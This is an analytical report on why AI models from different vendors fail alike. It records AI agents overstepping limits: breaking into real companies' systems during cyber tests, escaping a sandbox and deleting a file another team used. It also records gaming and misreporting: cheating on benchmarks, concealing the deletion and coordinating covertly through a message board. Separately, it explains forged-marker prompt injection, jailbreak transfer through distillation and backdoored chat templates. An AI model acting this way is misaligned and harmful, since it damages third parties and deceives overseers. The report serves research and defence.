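In one experiment, models had to say whether a passage had come from a tool. Some conversations had a misleading style. Others contained forged markers and used random web text, so that style gave no clue to the speaker. GPT-5.4 was misled more often by style than by forged markers. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever misled by style but often accepted forged markers. The exact wording of the question affected the results, so they are only a rough guide to how much each model relies on each cue.

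An attacker can imitate both at once. Edelman and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A model may refuse a harmful task whoever asks, so they compared how often each model did a task for the attacker with how often it did the same task for a real user. GPT-5.4 did the tasks 48% of the time for the attacker and 50% for the user. The attacker's rate ranged from 63% of the user's rate for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5, where the difference was within the margin of error. In a simpler test that mixed harmless and harmful tasks, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time on five of six models and 72.5% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

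These tests favoured the attacker because the software passed on special characters that many real tools would alter. With AgentDojo's usual format for tool output, the attack still worked well on GPT-5.4 but not on Claude Opus 5, while with another common format it worked on both. The software around a model can therefore make a large difference to whether the attack works, but a company should not assume that its own format is safe.

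None of the leading models from three vendors reliably identifies the speaker, though this shared weakness differs somewhat between them. For example, an attack that relies only on style may fail on Gemini, while one that combines style with forged markers can work on models from all three vendors.

### Ordinary conflicts between instructions

Role schemes also matter when nobody is attacking, for example when a company and its customer ask for different date formats. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested such conflicts on 14 open models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They kept the wording of each instruction fixed and changed its position, its role and the label identifying its source.

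Qwen and gpt-oss models often resolved the same conflict between instructions differently. When the operator's policy came first, in the system message for Qwen or the developer message for gpt-oss, and a later instruction conflicted with it, every Qwen model usually followed the later instruction. The gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they acted at all. A company that moved its application from gpt-oss to Qwen could therefore find the new model following different instructions, even though both accept the same list of messages.

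In tasks that involved using tools or writing files, all 14 models also gave more weight to a label saying who was speaking than to the message's actual role. An operator's policy prevailed less often when it was in the real system or developer message than when the same text was in a user message, labeled as the operator's policy. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points.

Position mattered too. When one message contained two conflicting instructions, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, whereas OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives precedence to the later of two instructions with equal rank. Ye and colleagues also found an effect of position inside gpt-oss-20b. Untagged text at the start of a conversation registered almost entirely as system text, while a genuine system message placed 100 tokens later registered as only 5% system text.

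Laddha and colleagues tested models from only two companies, so the habits those models share may not extend to all vendors. But such mistakes could easily go unnoticed, because when the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, they pointed out the conflict or hedged in at most 3% of replies.

### Why ordinary training leaves the weakness in place

To identify the speaker reliably, a model only has to find the most recent genuine marker and read the role name that follows it. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with just two layers could do this, provided that outsiders cannot produce genuine markers.

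Ordinary conversations do not force a model to learn that rule, because all the cues agree. User messages have user tags, sound like something a user would write, and follow something that looks like a marker. A model that relies on any one of these cues will do well in training, and its mistakes will appear only when someone makes the cues conflict. Models from many companies could have this same weakness even if the companies never shared data, since they all train on conversations in which users sound like users.

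Edelman and colleagues tested this on small models trained from scratch. Models trained on ordinary conversations relied on content. Further training against misleading content made them rely on markers, but they did not distinguish genuine markers from imitations. The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen3.5-27B, one against misleading style and the other against forged markers. The table shows how often each version correctly identified the speaker in attacks it had not been trained on.

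| Attack | Original model | Trained against misleading style | Trained against forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading style | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged markers in Qwen's format | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Forged markers in other formats | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Each version learned to resist the attack it was trained against very well, but learned almost nothing about the other attack. Vendors that have concentrated on different attacks may therefore have different weaknesses. Training against both attacks might work better, but Edelman and colleagues expect that more sophisticated imitations could still succeed.

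### Training models to rank instructions

The usual defence is to train models to follow an order of authority, which researchers at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace and colleagues, 2024). They showed that fine-tuning a model on artificial conflicts between instructions makes it better at resisting the lower-ranking ones, according to *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026).

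A more recent version comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI. They define the order of authority as a procedure. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy speaker i, counting from the highest rank to the lowest. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

For example, if the railway company limits replies to 50 words and a traveller asks for 500, the model can't satisfy both, so it ignores the traveller's request. If the traveller asks for a reply in French, the model can reply in French within the 50-word limit. Taken literally, the rule would also have the model follow any instruction on a web page that doesn't conflict with another instruction, whereas the *Model Spec* gives tool output no authority by default.

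Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning, while another model kept looking for lower-ranking messages that would make GPT-5-Mini break a rule. A short program checked each reply. The tasks were easy apart from the conflicting instructions, so a failure usually meant the model had followed the wrong one. Some tasks penalised unnecessary refusals, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything that looked suspicious.

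Across 16 tests, the share of replies that respected the order of authority rose from 84.1% to 94.1% after training. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model. Using a second copy of the model to check replies reduced the 11.7% success rate to 7.1%. The training had little effect on science and mathematics scores, but the model won 66% of comparisons with OpenAI's older o1 model in ordinary chat, down from 71% before training.

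This is a substantial gain with a modest drawback. Some of the gain carried over to attacks and tasks that were not in the training data, so the model had learned more than a list of known attacks. But new attacks could still be found. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack the finished version, the attacking model's success rate gradually rose.

Ranking speakers correctly does not help a model that mistakes one speaker for another. A model that always ranks the user above a web page will still obey the page if it mistakes the page's text for the user's. Training on conflicting instructions may also help a model recognize who is speaking. Guo and colleagues' model did become better at resisting fake system messages, but their tests mostly measure which instruction the model follows, not why.

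Resistance varies widely between models with similar role schemes. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations and found that they respected the order of authority between 32.9% and 97.8% of the time. On average, they put system messages above users in 84.6% of cases, but users above tools in only 69.6%. A model that did well on the first kind of conflict did not necessarily do well on the second. Some vendors' training therefore works much better than others', even when their models use the same roles.

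### Checking what the model believes

A vendor can also check for role confusion while the model is running by comparing each message's actual source, which its software records, with the role the model appears to have assigned. Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent a passage. This worked until the attacker told the model to give a false answer. The method then detected almost none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and only a quarter of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

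They had more success with role probes. Unlike Ye and colleagues, they trained the probes on whole conversations instead of single messages, and filled the conversations with random tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on style. On the same two models, the probes detected more than 99% of the attacks that had succeeded at least once in eight attempts, with no false alarms on the harmless test conversations.

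This defence needs access to a model's activations, so a company that rents a closed model has to rely on the vendor to provide it. It also leaves the model unchanged, unlike designs that separate instructions from data inside the model. It detects only cases where the model mistakes the source of an instruction, so it would miss an attack in which the model correctly identifies an instruction as coming from a web page and follows it anyway.

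## Shared training data, recipes and teacher models

Models from different vendors confuse one speaker with another partly because they all learn from conversations in which user messages have a typical style. Training can also make models alike in other ways, because developers collect much of the same text from the web, use similar training steps, and sometimes train a new model on an existing model's answers. Weaknesses that arise this way do not depend on role tags, so models with completely different chat templates can share them.

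### How training makes models alike

If a widely copied web page contains a mistake, every developer who collects the page trains on the mistake. Later training adds similarities, because most vendors want an assistant that is helpful, polite and unwilling to do harm, and they use similar methods to train it.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models from more than a dozen labs to pick a word, four times each. "Serendipity" made up 41% of the answers, and 27 models gave it at least once. When the models were asked for a tree, 94% of the answers were "oak". When asked for a word in other languages, the models converged on different ones, such as "cat" in Japanese and "sun" in Russian. A chat template stays the same across languages, so it cannot explain these differences. "Serendipity" is also uncommon in English, so the models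 are not just repeating the most frequent word. They may have learned it from people's answers to similar questions or from other models' output, but the experiment cannot show which.

Parikh also found a shared habit that could matter more. When a user suggested one of two reasonable options and added "maybe?", all 45 models tested agreed more often than when asked a neutral question, by 19.6 percentage points on average. Some of this may be sensible, because "maybe" also weakens the claim. Other habits differed by lab. When users pressured them, Google's models cited their own nature or rules three times as often as the average model, while Anthropic's tended to name the user's feelings.

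Distillation is a more direct route to shared faults. A developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, and the student may learn the teacher's faults along with its skills. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) give two examples in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into Qwen and Llama models, and other people have trained open models from five developers on text attributed to Anthropic's Claude Opus. A popular teacher could therefore pass the same faults to many otherwise different models, much as breeders spread one weakness through many lines of corn by adding the Texas cytoplasm.

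### Similar models and the same jailbreaks

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) tested whether similar models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, using 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered 10,329 adversarial inputs, which combined 33 known jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, ten times each. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

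The jailbreak's strength is the average of the ten scores, and its success is the highest score. A single answer would have been an unreliable measure of either, because the scores for nearly one input in five ranged from 0 to 1.

To measure similarity, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts. They recorded each model's internal representation of a prompt at the point where its reply would begin, and listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. Two models are similar if they tend to list the same neighbours:

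similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbouring pairs in the two models. For example, if two lists of 100 neighbours share 50 prompts, they contain 150 different prompts in total, and the similarity is 50/150, or one third. All the prompts are harmless, so the similarity is not simply a result of both models refusing the same requests.

In every pair of very similar models, a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other well. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity cannot be the only factor. The relationship was tighter among the larger models.

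Similar models often come from the same family, so the correlation cannot show which of the things they share lets a jailbreak transfer.

### Imitating harmless answers

Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made some models more similar. In each of three pairs of models from different families, they trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also included 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to preserve its ability to refuse. The training data contained none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

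Similarity rose in all three pairs. The largest increase was from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models' lists went from sharing about 44 neighbours to about 59. Jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher in all three pairs, both with standard jailbreaks and with new ones optimised against the student.

The result should worry vendors of closed models, because an attacker could collect ordinary answers from one without sending it anything suspicious. It also suggests that jailbreaks exploit something broader than gaps in safety training, since the student copied only harmless behaviour.

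The teacher did not change, so damage to the student's safeguards cannot have made the teacher easier to jailbreak. But the refusal examples may have affected the result by making the student harder to jailbreak. In that case, only the most powerful jailbreaks would still have counted as strong, and those are probably more likely to work on any model. The researchers compared each student with itself before training. Comparing it with a student trained on another model's harmless answers would show how much of the result depends on imitating this particular teacher.

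### Counting the attacks

Transfer between two models is not quite what an attacker who wants to break many models cares about. One attack might defeat most of them, or each might need its own. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure of this called systemic adversarial robustness:

SAR = k / M

M is the number of models in a group, and k is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together break a chosen share of them. A low value means a few attacks are enough. If no set of attacks can break the chosen share, the value is 1.

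Suppose two groups of four models each face four attacks. In the first group, each attack breaks a different model. In the second, one attack breaks all four models and the others break none. The average attack success rate is 25% in both groups, because each model resists three of the four attacks. But an attacker needs all four attacks to break every model in the first group, so its SAR is 4/4 = 1. One attack is enough to break every model in the second group, so its SAR is 1/4 = 0.25. If breaking half of the models is enough, the first group's SAR falls to 0.5, while the second group's stays at 0.25.

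Real attackers can choose from a practically unlimited number of inputs, so nobody can check every combination. The researchers instead search for one attack that breaks as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This can overestimate how many attacks are needed to break every model. Suppose one attack breaks models 1, 2 and 3, and another breaks 4, 5 and 6. Two attacks are enough, but a search that starts with an attack on models 1, 2, 4 and 5 may need two more to break 3 and 6. The search may also miss some attacks, which would make the group look safer than it is.

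### Training several models on one teacher

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested two groups of language models before and after distillation. One had eight models from five developers, and the other had five Qwen models and one Llama. They trained both groups on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group, over 100 harmful requests.

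| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Robustness fell at every step, but unevenly. The eight-model group lost 29% of its robustness in total, and DeepSeek-R1 accounts for most of that loss. The six-model group lost 47%, with Claude Opus accounting for most of the loss.

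These figures do not show that sharing a teacher caused the fall. Angell and colleagues note that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards whoever the teacher is, and when each model in a group becomes easier to break, it usually takes fewer attacks to break them all. The study also counted a model as broken without any attack if it complied with a plain harmful request. The researchers compared each group only with itself before training, and had no control group in which every model learned from a different teacher.

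Another problem with the six-model group is that its members started as base models without safety training. Fine-tuning on a teacher's text may have made them better at answering questions in general, including harmful ones.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues partly address this by also distilling DeepSeek-R1 into ten small models. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of that group fell by 15.0%, while the models' individual robustness, the share of attacks each withstood, fell by only 5.3%. They see this as a sign that the group's robustness erodes faster than that of its members.

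But the two percentages can differ this much even if the models share nothing. If each attack has a 10% chance of breaking each model, independently of the others, it takes about 22 attacks to break 90% of the models, because 0.9²² is roughly 0.1. If the chance rises to 15%, individual robustness drops from 90% to 85%, a relative fall of less than 6%, but the number of attacks needed drops by about a third, to 14. The study's attacks were not random, so this is only an illustration.

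An experiment with 20 image classifiers is more convincing. The researchers trained all of them on 240,000 images of handwritten digits labelled by a single teacher. The number of attacks needed to break 85% of the classifiers fell substantially, while individual attack success rates hardly changed, so weaker individual models probably don't explain the drop. But the classifiers may have become more alike because they had all seen the same new images, rather than because one teacher had labelled them.

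Researchers could separate these effects fairly simply by training one group of models on a single teacher and a second group on a different teacher for each model, with the same prompts and amount of training. If it then took fewer attacks to break the first group, the shared teacher would be the likely cause.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait that its training data never mention, an effect called subliminal learning. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the 2025 work in which Cloud and colleagues discovered it. Cloud's team had a teacher that preferred a particular animal generate sequences of numbers, filtered out any explicit references to the animal, and trained a student on the rest. The student developed the same preference.

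This worked when teacher and student had the same starting model, but Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models whose training began from different random weights. According to their theory, two copies of one model respond in the same way to a change in their weights, so a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers tends to change its weights in the same direction as the teacher's had changed. The student can then acquire the teacher's preference too.

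*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the effect to a single direction in the model's activations. Moving the activations in that direction makes the model favour the animal and also changes which numbers it writes. The change in numbers differs between models. When the researchers steered an OLMo model with its own direction for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that a Qwen model with the same trait had written.

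The chat format can also affect whether a student model shows a trait it picked up from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for wolves. When the system message was the same in training and testing, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers about favourite animals, up from 9% before training. When the system message was empty in testing, the share was only 13%. The researchers traced the effect to text that appears in both training and testing, such as the default system message and the template's markers. A developer who tests a student with one system message could therefore miss a trait that appears with another.

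Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, and concluded that the effect is fragile. Tang and colleagues did find it with full training, in a much smaller model. They also found that a shared starting model helps but is not essential. Among small models trained on a teacher's numbers, 97% of students with the same starting model as the teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and their typical increase was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, the share fell to 19% and the typical increase to less than one point.

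When the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, the preference transferred more consistently between different models, passing in 26 of 30 pairs. A company that copies a rival's published answers usually sees only the text, so the weaker results are probably closer to its situation.

Ordinary prose may transmit more between models than numbers do. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed hidden preferences between model families through text that looked harmless, and even filters designed with full knowledge of the method could not reliably stop the transfer. They suggest that models learn similar associations in pre-training, so subtle word choices have much the same meaning across models.

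Subliminal learning is therefore most likely to matter among the many products built on one open model, although it may sometimes cross between vendors. Most of the evidence is about models passing on a preference for a particular animal, and a susceptibility to jailbreaks might not pass on in the same way.

### Image jailbreaks that failed to transfer

Some attacks seem to work only on the model they were made for. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues looked for images that would jailbreak several vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Images optimised against one model jailbroke that model but hardly ever another, unless the two were nearly identical.

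This is good evidence that a weakness in one model need not be shared by all of them. It does not contradict the experiments by Angell and colleagues, which used only text. A vision-language model has an extra component that converts pictures into a form the language model can use, so two models may have learned similar associations between words and still represent the same pixels quite differently. But a failed search cannot prove that no such image exists, and better search methods may find some.

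### Unequal rates of cheating

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the security company Gray Swan, shows how much models can differ even when they are trained in similar ways. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in how its work is judged instead of doing the work properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

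The test has 25 scenarios and covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Rates also varied widely among Google's models, with Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Similar training recipes clearly do not give every model the same tendency to cheat, and a vendor can apparently reduce the problem a great deal. But unequal rates do not show that models fail independently. If two models cheat at rates a and b, the rate at which both cheat on the same occasion can lie anywhere within these limits:

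max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both cheat) ≤ min(a, b)

Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash could both cheat on anywhere from 0% to 0.8% of occasions, and would do so on 0.5% if they cheated independently. Their overall rates would be the same whether Astra cheated only where Flash also did or only where Flash did not. The possible difference is larger for the three Google models. All three would cheat together on 0.9% of occasions if they cheated independently, but on 8.0% if the worse-behaved models cheated in every situation where a better-behaved one did.

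Corn fields in 1970 also had very unequal losses, although nearly all of them contained the same susceptible cytoplasm. Reinforcement learning could similarly give AI models a common tendency to cheat, which some vendors then suppress better than others. To test this, researchers would have to compare the models scenario by scenario and adjust for some scenarios eliciting more cheating than others, as with shared wrong answers on benchmarks.

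A low rate on one test may not carry over to another, either. Britain's AI Security Institute used an AI monitor, which may have missed some cases, to look for forbidden shortcuts in its cybersecurity tests. All five leading models it examined, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, took them, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

Agents that seldom cheat alone may also influence one another when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the work had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.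 Because cheating can spread through a team, the rate for an agent working alone is a poor guide to how often a team will fail.

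## Shared software and contractors around the models

Role tags, role schemes and training can give models from different vendors the same weakness. But a chat model also depends on other software to build its input and carry out its actions, and its developer may hire outside companies to test it. If several vendors rely on the same software or contractor, their models can fail for the same reason even if the models have little in common.

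### A template that could run any code

An open model's chat template is usually written in Jinja2, a general-purpose templating language, and runs every time someone sends a message. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) that users generally think of the template as mere formatting.

In 2024, researchers showed that this assumption could be dangerous in llama-cpp-python, a library that lets Python programs run downloaded models. The library executed the template in a model's file without restricting what the template could do, so anyone who loaded a file with a malicious template could end up running an attacker's code on their own computer. The flaw, CVE-2024-34359, did not involve the model's answers, so it made no difference which company had trained the model or how well.

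The fix is to run templates in a sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the computer. The flaw was in one library, and customers who use a closed model through its vendor's website do not load model files themselves. But a malicious file loaded with that library could be labeled as any vendor's model.

### Altered template files

A sandbox does not control what a template adds to the model's input. GGUF files bundle a model's weights with its template and other settings. Fogel and colleagues altered the templates in these files but not the weights. The models behaved normally until a user's message contained a particular phrase. The template then added a hidden instruction with the authority of a system message.

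The researchers tested 18 models from seven families on four programs for running them. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In another test, the models included a web link of the attacker's choice in more than 80% of their answers. The researchers found no measurable change when the phrase was absent, so someone who tried a downloaded model in the usual way would probably notice nothing. Hugging Face's automated security scans did not detect the altered files.

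Two benchmarks for AI agents include defences against prompt injection, but none of the defences tested stopped the altered-template attack. They look for instructions in the material a model reads, whereas the altered template writes its instruction into the prompt. The template also uses the model's genuine markers, so a tokenizer that blocks forged ones would not help. Even a model that followed the order of authority perfectly would obey, because the instruction arrives as a genuine system message. Fogel and colleagues suspect that better instruction-following makes models easier to exploit this way.

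This attack therefore relies heavily on chat conventions. The seven families use different tags, but their templates have a similar structure, and the models all give special weight to system messages.

The attacker still has to get people to download the altered file. This may be easier because model developers often release only the full-sized weights, and volunteers make the compressed files that many people use. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, which contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A harmful change to a widely copied template could therefore spread to many files, while a change to a single file affects only the people who download it.

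The small number of templates should also make checking easier. Users can compare a file's template with the developer's original, and Hugging Face could examine a few thousand templates much more thoroughly than 1.8 million files. A difference would not prove bad intent, since some people change templates to fix them. Fogel and colleagues note that open models lack the standards that other software has for proving where a file came from.

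Customers of closed models can also share a weak point if they use a gateway, a library that lets one application send requests to many vendors. In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a widely used gateway. A compromised gateway can expose a customer's messages and access keys for every vendor they use through it, so having a second vendor doesn't help if requests to both pass through the same gateway. Affected customers need to remove the compromised version and replace any keys it could have read. The shared message-list format makes gateways easier to build, but an attack on the library doesn't depend on how any model reads its role tags.

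### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of information. Developers run such tests with some safeguards switched off to find out what the model can do.

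Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, followed a review of 141,006 test runs. All three involved test environments from Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. The model was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in an environment built by the same contractor. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

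In four of those runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It copied user data and, in at least one run, deleted a user's account. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

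The other two incidents began when the intended target became unavailable. In one, the test environment shut down an unreleased research model's target after 24 hours. The model searched for the target and broke into an unrelated organisation's system. In the other, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it from ending the task. It then broke into a third party's machine, trying to give up seven more times along the way.

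### Which developers shared the contractor

Three other developers have confirmed that their models broke into real systems during Irregular's tests. OpenAI named Irregular in its 4 August statement, *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (2026). A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Google confirmed the details of a newspaper report about its Gemini models, according to *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026).

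| Developer | Basis for linking the case to Irregular | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own report | Broke into outside systems in four incidents |
| OpenAI | Its own statement | Attacked a real website that shared the fictional target's name, and used credentials it found |
| Meta | Its spokesperson's statement | Exploited a security flaw at another company |
| Google | Its confirmation of a press report | Entered three companies' systems, two with login details found online and one by guessing a password |

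Models from different developers attacked the same real website, which is unusually direct evidence of a common cause. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company chose a fictional name without realising it matched a real domain. Several customers' models then mistook the site for part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts there that looked like the work of contestants, and Anthropic suspects that other AI models had created them.

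Anthropic's first three incidents each happened in a different evaluation scenario, and only one involved a clash of names. Irregular, however, attributes the problem to a single scenario and says the later disclosures are therefore not materially separate incidents. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objects that several incidents can have the same root cause and still be separate, which is a better description. The open connection let Anthropic's models reach all their victims, and the clash of names led some models to choose the same victim.

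The break-ins were spread over several months. Anthropic's fourth incident dates from January, the earliest of its other incidents from April, and Google's from May. The disclosures came close together mainly because people had started to look. OpenAI reported a different incident on 21 July, and Anthropic began its review two days later. Anthropic told Irregular its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google also learned of its case at the end of July but did not think it needed to tell the public, who heard about it only in September.

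The open connection usually did no visible harm, unlike the CrowdStrike update, which crashed computers almost immediately. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. But developers order many runs. Suppose that one run in 20,000 leads to a break-in, and that runs are independent once the connection is open. If four developers each order 100,000 runs, there is a 97% chance that all four will have at least one break-in. With 5,000 runs each, the chance is about 0.2%. So incidents at four developers are not strong evidence that their models are unusually alike, provided that each model has at least a slight tendency to attack real systems and gets enough opportunities.

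Sharing a contractor may also have sped up the response. Once one customer found the problem, Irregular could check its records on the others and disable the faulty evaluation for everyone.

### Two incidents with different causes

The incident that OpenAI reported on 21 July did not involve Irregular. Several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark and had used an internal message board to help one another without the company's knowledge. Nobody had left a connection open by mistake. Because all the models came from OpenAI, the incident is a serious case of one company's agents failing together, but not evidence of a failure across vendors.

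In a July test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's intended limits. According to OpenAI, two involved its GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved models from another lab. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the test.

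GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. The institute found no evidence of harm. The instructions named some systems as out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible contributing cause.

Sol also reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. This could happen more often as more agents work on the open internet.

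### A common contractor or a common disposition

The break-ins in Irregular's tests required two things: a connection to the outside world and a model willing to attack what it found there. If C is an open connection and A is an attack on a real system, then

P(A) = P(C) × P(A | C)

where P(A | C) is the chance of an attack if the connection is open. The formula assumes that the model cannot break out by itself, so it does not cover the Hugging Face incident. A careless contractor raises P(C) for all its customers. A disposition that many models share, such as pursuing a task despite signs that the target is real, raises P(A | C).

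In its September assessment, Anthropic calls the misconfiguration the "proximate cause" and says the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. But it also describes a second failure, in the models. They tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and they were reckless in pursuing their task. In July, Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. It later decided it had relied too much on what the models said they believed.

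Irregular argues that the incident with the real website reveals little about any particular model, because the site's security was so poor that most leading models could break in. The poor security explains why the attacks succeeded, but not why the models kept attacking a real company.

Anthropic investigated this by replaying the incidents with small changes. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's actions, one at a time, and asked whether each came from a real or simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the original model had clearly recognised signs of the real internet in only 1% of cases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because nobody had asked the original model the question, but the gap is very large. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during a period when it was trying to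 work out whether the system was real.

Stronger evidence that it was acting on a real system did not necessarily make Mythos 5 more careful. Researchers added signs that the system was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time, much as before. It abandoned its original route to PyPI only when it was told outright in a message that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

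Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but wrongly assumed that it had permission to attack. A record showing that the business had existed for years reduced the model's engagement with the site only from 69% of replays to about 67%. When the site displayed a notice forbidding access, the rate fell to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading rather than attacking. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation, and generally assumed the machines it found were part of the exercise.

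These models all come from one company, but they justified their actions in different ways and differed in how readily they caused harm. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%. The rates may be too high, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were right when they concluded that the exercise was a simulation. Still, a disposition that varies this much within one company is unlikely to be a fixed property of chat models.

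Anthropic tested only its own models, so its experiments cannot show whether other developers' models have the same disposition. The UK institute's test is better evidence, since models from two vendors exceeded their limits without any misconfiguration, though they shared a tester and a set of incomplete instructions. Google's case is evidence against a shared disposition. Gemini reportedly took no information from the companies it entered, apparently because it had identified them as the wrong targets, and a Google executive said that it had "acted appropriately". That is generous, since Gemini had guessed a real company's password, but it did stop sooner than Opus 4.7.

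The contractor is therefore the better-supported explanation for why four developers had such similar incidents. The models must also have been disposed to press on, or the open connection would have done no harm, but it is unclear how similar that disposition was across vendors. Researchers could find out by running all the models in the same sealed copy of the test and comparing when they tried to leave it.

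### Where a common disposition could come from

If the models share a disposition, it most likely comes from how they are trained. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are simulated, so its models may have learned to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are unsure. Other developers probably use many simulated tasks too, since letting an untrained agent practise on real systems would be dangerous.

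Training tasks can also reward a model for getting around obstacles. During a review in the spring of 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks or opportunities to cheat. It later trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on flawed environments as an experiment. This version carried out a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack in 38% of simulated runs, while none of the eight ordinary models tested did so.

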